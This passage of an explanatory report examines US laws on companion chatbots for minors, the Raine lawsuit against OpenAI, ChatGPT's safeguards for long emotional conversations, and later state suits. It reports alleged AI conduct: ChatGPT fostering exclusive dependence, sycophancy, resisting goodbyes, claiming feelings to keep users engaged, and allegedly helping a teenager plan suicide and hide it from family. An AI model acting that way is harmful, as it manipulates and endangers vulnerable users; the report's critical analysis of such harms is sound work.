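| No discouraging breaks | Messages that resisted a goodbye kept adults chatting longer in a randomised experiment |
| No excessive flattery | Approving replies made adults surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel |
| Limits on time | Adults assigned to take a two-week break from AI became slightly less lonely |
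| No memory by default | Memory had little effect on attachment in a month-long trial |
| No push notifications | No experiment among those described here |

All of these experiments were on adults, but the rules protect minors, who may respond more strongly or in different ways. The rule on breaks may also fail to cover the most effective tactic, because a company whose character offers a selfie could argue that the offer does not discourage a break.

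Rules on design are harder to apply than rules on notices. An inspector can easily check whether a notice appears, but has to judge whether praise was excessive. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 14-year-old writes that her dog has died, most people would think a chatbot rude not to ask "How are you feeling?", but that is a question about her emotions. A company afraid of penalties may train its chatbot to change the subject instead.

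Prosecutors could reduce the vagueness by testing products in bulk, as De Freitas's team did with its 1,200 farewells. Sending 200 goodbyes from a child's account would show whether a character regularly tries to keep the child from leaving or does so only in isolated cases. Such testing would suit Adam's Law, which requires reasonable measures and so does not make a company liable for every isolated improper reply.

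Rules about what a chatbot may say are also easier to challenge on constitutional grounds than a default time limit. The judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to decide whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. A company that sued to block either state's list of forbidden statements would raise that question again.

### What is in force, and who enforces it

As of December 2026, SB 243 and New York's reminder law both apply in full, except for SB 243's reporting requirement. On 1 January 2027, Adam's Law deletes the section of SB 243 on known minors, including the three-hour reminder, because it sets no later date for the deletion. Its own rules on notices and time limits start on 1 July 2027. Read literally, the two California laws leave the state without any required reminder for children for six months. Companies must still give a notice when a reasonable person would be misled,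 and must still have a crisis protocol. They could switch off the reminder for those six months, but they have little reason to do so if they must rebuild it in July.

There appears to have been no public enforcement action so far under SB 243 or New York's reminder law. States that have sued chatbot companies have relied mostly on older laws. Kentucky used its consumer-protection law against Character Technologies, and eight states did the same when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Because these laws already forbid companies to mislead customers, a specific duty to disclose mainly helps prosecutors when they cannot prove deception.

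The newer laws give prosecutors more enforcement options. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of models trained on unlawfully collected data. In California, penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

The first reports under SB 243 are due from July 2027, and the first child safety audits under Adam's Law are due by January 2029. Auditors will have to describe the tests a company ran to check its safeguards, which nobody has yet required of a chatbot company in California. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the full report will stay confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Character.AI, whose advertising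 revenue peaked at $2.5 million a month, would have been far below that threshold.

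## ChatGPT's safeguards for long and emotional conversations

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and California named its 2026 law on children and chatbots after him. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The same month, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI has since added several more safeguards and reports that ChatGPT now responds much better to people in distress, though its figures describe the chatbot's replies and give little information about what happened to the people who read them.

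### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it within months. In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (Edelson PC), his parents blame five features of GPT-4o: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and availability at any hour. When Adam told ChatGPT that he was close only to it and to his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see" and described itself as "Still listening. Still your friend." His parents also allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and urged him to hide his intentions from his family.

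The Raines trace this behaviour to two changes in OpenAI's rules. They say the first version of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model instead not to "change or quit the conversation" and to let users "feel heard and understood", almost the words Weizenbaum had used about ELIZA. The model was still told not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care with them. The Raines believe OpenAI made both changes to protect engagement.

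OpenAI may have had a kinder motive. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't answer that" may feel rejected at the worst moment, while a chatbot that stays in the conversation can keep directing them to help. The wording of the rules doesn't settle which motive OpenAI had. The Raines add that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, after the second change. But he was also becoming more unwell in those months, so the timing is weak evidence that the new rule caused the rise.

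### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied in court on 25 November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. An extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre shows that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

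The misuse argument does not convincingly explain what went wrong, whatever its legal merit. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to people in crisis, so the company clearly expects such users. The argument about causes is stronger because a history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to say what would have happened to Adam without the chatbot.

The 100 referrals support both sides' arguments. ChatGPT repeatedly detected a crisis and made a referral, as its designers intended, but it had no stronger response to offer.

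OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted Adam's chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. If the court agrees, outsiders will be able to check some of the quotations against their context.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but several causes are plausible given how language models work.

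A model composes each reply from the conversation so far. At the start there is little text, so its replies mostly reflect its training. After weeks in the same thread, the text may run to tens of thousands of words in one mood, many of them the model's own. If the model has agreed with 40 gloomy remarks, it will most likely agree with the next one. Developers may also have trained it on few conversations of that length. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text, the software may also drop or shorten the oldest messages, which may include the user's first mention of suicide.

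A question that seems harmless alone can be alarming given what the user wrote an hour ago, or last week in a different chat. Classifiers, the programs that screen conversations by sorting text into categories, will miss this if they examine one message at a time. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through replies they should have blocked.

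Long use is risky even if the replies never get worse. Suppose one reply in 1,000, at random, goes badly wrong. The chance of at least one bad reply among *n* is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for 10 replies, 26% for 300 and 63% for 1,000. The people who use ChatGPT most would receive most of the bad replies.

### What triggers each safeguard

OpenAI introduced its safeguards piecemeal, and they respond to different things.

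| Safeguard | In use by | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | August 2025 | A very long session | ChatGPT suggests a pause |
| Parental controls | September 2025 | A parent's settings, or signs of distress | Limits on use, or an alert to the parent |
| Routing | September 2025 | A sensitive or emotional conversation | A different model replies |
| Training against dependence | October 2025 | The user's own words | ChatGPT encourages contact with other people |
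| Safety summaries | May 2026 | Serious warning signs in an earlier chat | ChatGPT replies more cautiously in later chats |
| Age prediction | June 2026 | Signs that the user is a minor | Protections meant for minors |

The break reminder is the crudest safeguard because it depends on time and ignores content. It interrupts someone who has spent the afternoon rewriting a CV just as it does someone in despair, and it may never reach a person who has 20 short conversations a day. OpenAI lists the reminders among its improvements but does not report whether anyone takes the breaks.

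Parental controls let parents restrict how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if the system detects possible distress. An alert can bring in someone who can act, which a chatbot's reply cannot do. But it helps only in families that use the controls, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no numbers. OpenAI was then preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify.

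OpenAI mentioned age prediction in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Such a system estimates whether a user is a minor instead of trusting a typed birthday. It misses some teenagers and wrongly restricts some adults. A company can choose which mistake is more common, but it can't avoid both. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, a cautious setting might identify 90 of them but also restrict 90 adults, while a looser one might identify 60 teenagers and restrict 10 adults.

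Routing passes a sensitive conversation to a model that OpenAI considers safer, so the company could protect people who had chosen GPT-4o without retraining it.

To reduce emotional dependence on ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed guides that distinguish healthy use from warning signs, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations. OpenAI uses the guides, which also describe good and bad replies, to train and score the model. In a sample reply from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), ChatGPT tells a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people that it is "here to add to the good things people give you" and cannot replace them.

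The advice is sound, but the same reply opens by telling the user that ChatGPT is "really glad" they enjoy talking to it, and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier than talking to people. The question may prompt useful reflection, but it also invites the user to keep talking, and the reply claims a feeling even though it is meant to reduce attachment. In another sample, for a frightened user with delusions, ChatGPT recommends a doctor or a friend and then adds, "Let's keep talking." OpenAI evidently wants the model to discourage dependence without ending the conversation, which is close to the policy the Raines object to.

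Safety summaries address warning signs spread over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model writes short factual notes about serious risks of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and that ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time. The Raines list memory among the dangers of GPT-4o, but here it is used as a safeguard. California's new law will require memory between children's chats to be off by default, with some exceptions, so OpenAI may have to show that these notes fall outside the rule.

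### How many people depend on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. If the share was the same in February 2026, when OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, that was about 1.35 million people. The company gave the same share for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. These groups overlap.

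Such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose that 500 people in a million are dependent and that a classifier finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.11% of everybody else, or about 1,100 people, it flags 1,500 in total, three times the true number. OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote. A classifier could also undercount, since it cannot detect dependence that never appears in what people type. A weekly figure also understates the number of people affected over a year if they are not the same people every week.

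Even so, the estimate covers ordinary users as well as the heavy voice-mode users OpenAI and MIT had studied, and it comes from a company with little reason to exaggerate.

### How much the replies improved

OpenAI said that undesired replies in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%. It calculated its figures in several ways, using different comparisons.

| Published | What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
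|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Poor replies in mental health emergencies | GPT-4o | Down by more than 25% |
| October 2025 | Poor replies on emotional dependence in real use | GPT-5 as of August | Down by about 80% |
| October 2025 | Automated test on emotional dependence, over 1,000 hard conversations | Previous GPT-5 | Good replies up from 50% to 97% |
| October 2025 | Clinicians' verdicts on 507 replies about emotional dependence | GPT-4o | Poor replies down by 42% |
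| May 2026 | Safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm | Before the update | "Improved by 50%" |

The October results on dependence are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had said in August that the first GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the October model should have improved more on GPT-4o than on the first GPT-5. But clinicians found that it gave 42% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, while in the automated test it gave 94% fewer than the first GPT-5 (3 failures per 100 instead of 50). Different test conversations may explain some of the gap. The automated test also scores replies against the guides that OpenAI used in training, so it partly measures how well the model learned those guides. The clinicians' figure is more believable, and it is still a large improvement.

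OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but it assembled the network they belonged to, whose members also advised the company and wrote ideal replies. The clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Choosing between two verdicts at random would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians shared a standard, though a loose one. A user may well get a reply that psychologists would disagree about.

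The measure changed again in May 2026. The new tests covered suicide, self-harm and violence but not emotional dependence, so they can't be used to check the October result. "Improved by 50%" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI could have meant a relative gain or percentage points. If 40 of 100 replies were safe before the update, a relative gain of 50% would bring that to 60, while a gain of 50 percentage points would bring it to 90.

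OpenAI promised in October to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models, but warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools would keep changing. A newer model's better score could therefore reflect an improvement in the model, an easier test or a narrower definition of emotional reliance.

### Better replies and better lives

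Adam Raine's case shows why counting good replies is not enough to judge ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, and a test that grades each reply separately would probably have counted many of those replies as successes.

The same could happen with dependence. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT every night for a month that he prefers it to his friends, and each time it kindly suggests that he call one of them. All 30 replies would pass the test. But if he never calls, he ends the month as isolated as he began it, and perhaps more so, because he has spent 30 pleasant evenings with the chatbot.

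Outside tests have a similar limit. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described a test in which Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his co-authors put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots. Clinicians helped to grade the questions by risk. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, but their responses to slightly less direct high-risk questions varied. The test is useful because OpenAI did not design it, but questions asked one at a time cannot show how a chatbot behaves after weeks of conversation, where OpenAI itself identified the weakness.

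Researchers would have to follow users over time, as OpenAI and MIT did for a month, to find out whether they fare better with the safeguards. OpenAI could introduce a new safeguard to random groups at different times and compare them. Such an experiment could ethically vary the wording of a reply about friends, but withholding a crisis hotline would be indefensible.

### Too intrusive or too weak

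Many adults object to the safeguards because they did not ask for them. Being routed to a different model was one of the complaints in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Most people who mention a break-up or a bereavement are in no danger, so a system cautious enough to identify the few who are will treat many others as if they were at risk. The change of tone can feel like rejection, and people with the fewest other sources of support may feel it most.

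OpenAI reports that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without safety summaries. This is reassuring about everyday chats, where the summaries should seldom matter, but less so about the emotional conversations that prompted the complaints. The tests in *FIGS* suggest that some of the coldness people complain of may also be a side effect of making models less sycophantic.

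These safeguards also raise privacy concerns, because software has to examine what people confide to spot distress. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it passed threats against others to human reviewers, who could inform the police, but that it did not report self-harm to the police out of respect for users' privacy. Some families would want it to go further, but some users would stop confiding in ChatGPT if it did.

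Critics who find the safeguards too weak cite cases that the safeguards would have missed. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families suing OpenAI, describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers allege that he had no history of mental illness and that the chatbot drew him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that persuaded him life was suffering. If they are right, a safeguard triggered by signs of distress might have come too late. His father, Charbel, asks "what is the purpose of engaging with children?", a question that adjusting ChatGPT's replies would not answer. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, while OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT, with stronger protections.

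The accounts of two plaintiffs suggest, if accurate, that OpenAI cannot protect everyone at risk by looking for minors or people with a known mental illness. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, had no diagnosis of mental illness before his crisis began in May 2025, according to the amended complaint from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2025). Jacob Irwin, the plaintiff in Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025), was a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional.

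Critics also doubt that OpenAI wants people to rely on ChatGPT less. The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. By October, nine months later, the company was training the model to send users back to real people. OpenAI may have changed its strategy, or different departments may want different things. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the company also set a goal that month of raising daily use.

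### The lawsuits since Raine

Fortune (2025) reported that people who blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. By February 2026 a court had coordinated several of the California cases in one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and plaintiffs have continued to file there. In June a Canadian mother, Kristie Carrier, sued over the death of her daughter Alice, alleging defective design and failure to warn in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026). The Habib family and three other plaintiffs sued on 14 October.

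Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state criticizes ChatGPT's sycophancy, which it says is "designed to act like a friend" to teenagers (Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). It wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026).

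On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The lawsuits share lawyers and long passages of text, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* also emphasizes deception.

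OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for minors, which it called "industry-leading". According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it also mentioned ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features introduced in August. This response is reasonable against a charge that OpenAI did nothing, but weaker against a charge that it misled the public, because the states can reply that OpenAI promised safety before it had these protections or before it knew whether they worked.

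Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust and keep them engaged. Simulated empathy is therefore central to the deception claim, even though ChatGPT's users generally know that it is software. Whether a court finds a reply such as "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" deceptive could depend on whether it considers the effect on a reasonable adult or on a lonely 14-year-old.

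Politics may have influenced the timing. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, is funding the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans, though the exception, Arizona's Kris Mayes, makes the same case. None of this affects whether the allegations are true, which no court appears to have ruled on yet in the states' cases or the Raines'.
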